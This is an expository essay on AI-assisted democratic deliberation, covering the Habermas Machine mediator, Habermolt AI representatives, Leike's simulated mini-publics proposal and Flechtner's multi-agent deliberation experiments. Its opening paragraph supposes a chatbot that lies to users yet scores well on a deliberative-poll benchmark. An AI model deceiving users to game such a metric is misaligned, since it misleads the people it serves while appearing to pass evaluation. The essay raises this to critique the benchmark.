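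Matching the poll's averages is also weak evidence about how a chatbot changes users' views. A chatbot could lie to users and still score well if its lies pushed them the same way as the poll. This is one reason developers shouldn't train models to maximize the score, which Hewitt and colleagues also advise against. The benchmark's independence is also in question, because more than half of the proposals come from Meta's own forum on chatbots, and Meta makes one of the six models. Anyone using the benchmark to check whether a company's chatbot serves the company's interests should prefer a standard that the company didn't help create.

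### AI as a mediator

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with different opinions can accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
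2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and picks a winner.
4. The members criticize the winning statement, and the machine uses their comments to write a new set.

Participants also ranked some of the drafts themselves. They endorsed the machine's statements more than statements written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

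Tessler and colleagues see the method as a partial answer to James Fishkin's trilemma, that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. A machine can process thousands of opinions, and its designers can choose exactly how to weigh them, which is a moral choice. Suppose three people rate statement A at 9, 9 and 2, and statement B at 6, 6 and 5. A wins by 20 to 17 if the scores are added up, but B wins if only the least satisfied person's score counts. An earlier version of the system could use either rule, and participants might reasonably disagree about which is fair.

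The political scientist Maurice Flechtner objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that people can like a statement without having reasoned together. "Any change to the voting age deserves careful study" might please everyone because it doesn't say whether the age should change. The fall in division suggests that some participants changed their minds, but they never questioned one another directly, so a supporter of votes at 16 didn't have to answer a teacher who opposed it. Flechtner suggests using a survey like the DRI to find out whether people's reasons and preferences became consistent with each other, which would be a fair test and fairly cheap to add.

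### Sending an AI representative

Even with a mediator, people still have to read and write. Habermolt, a public website, lets an AI agent do this for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank those that others propose. The site combines the rankings to choose a winning statement, and users can correct their agents at any time.

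The agents don't seem to capture much of what distinguishes their users from one another. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic (identical texts score 1). The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may have had stronger views. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from notes began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", which 36 people would be unlikely to do by themselves. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

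Users rarely notice or fix such problems. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site lets agents contribute to discussions their users don't know about. It emails each user once a week about an action that may have misrepresented them.

Low and colleagues also ask whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents. If two agents exchange excellent arguments about nuclear power without their users present, the users' own views stay the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants considered opinions.

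### Simulating the whole forum

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested going further and using a language model to simulate mini-publics. He noted that AI systems already face questions such as whether to refuse a racist joke, and may later help decide which drugs are safe to approve. Mini-publics could not meet to discuss every such question. Leike proposed recording some of them discussing questions about values and training the model on the records, so that it could simulate such discussions when new questions came up. He offered the idea for discussion, not as OpenAI's plan. His subtitle refers to "coherent extrapolated volition", an older proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

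Flechtner has tested whether ordinary models can deliberate like people. His 1,980 runs used groups of five AI agents, 12 topics from real mini-publics and 11 combinations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds, and in the rest they took the survey twice without discussion. The table compares the groups that discussed a topic with human groups.

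| | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Average gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

The DRI gain in the table is for agents that were told how to deliberate well. The agents were polite and gave reasons, but they seldom defended incompatible positions. They did best on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, and their DRI fell on Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala.

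The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because human participants had expert witnesses and usually days to think, while the models had two rounds of discussion. Groups that begin by agreeing may also have less room to improve. The difference in diversity is harder to explain this way, because it existed before the discussion began. Mixing models from different companies raised diversity only to about 9.5.

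Flechtner also gave the agents different outlooks, based on what real participants had said in surveys. This raised diversity to 27.7, above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had come to agree more about both. He takes this as a sign that models fit their values to their policies. But the agents had instructions to keep consistently to their assigned viewpoints, so an agent that changed its mind would have been disobeying. The pilot had only 60 runs on three topics, and it doesn't settle the matter.

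None of this directly refutes Leike, because Flechtner did not test models trained on records of deliberation. But it shows that polite discussion in a transcript is no evidence that a simulation works. Flechtner concludes that AI can help people deliberate, for example by translating or summarizing, but that we should not yet count its opinions as contributions in their own right.

### Which conditions each approach meets

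The table gives a rough judgment of how each approach affects the conditions of ideal deliberation, compared with an ordinary opinion survey.

| Approach | What it improves | What it loses or leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Company deliberative poll | Information; equal chances to speak | Freedom to raise any question; inclusion of people outside the chosen countries |
| County assembly | Information; decision by argument | Inclusion of people who decline or live elsewhere |
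| Mass consultation without discussion | Inclusion | Information; decision by argument |
| AI mediator | Equal weight for each opinion; some exchange of criticism | Direct questions and answers between participants |
| AI representatives | Inclusion of people with little time | Sincerity, if users don't check what agents say for them; persuasion of the users themselves |
| Simulated forum | Freedom from fear and group pressure | Inclusion and sincerity, because no affected person takes part |

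A simulated forum has the weakest claim to authority, since none of the people who must live with the result had any say in it. It might still provide evidence of what a real forum would decide. Developers could test this by publishing the model's prediction of a citizens' assembly's result before the assembly meets. Several accurate predictions would be a good reason to consult the model on similar questions. They would be a much weaker reason to trust it on questions unlike any that a real assembly had discussed, which might include how people should treat an AI that claims to suffer.
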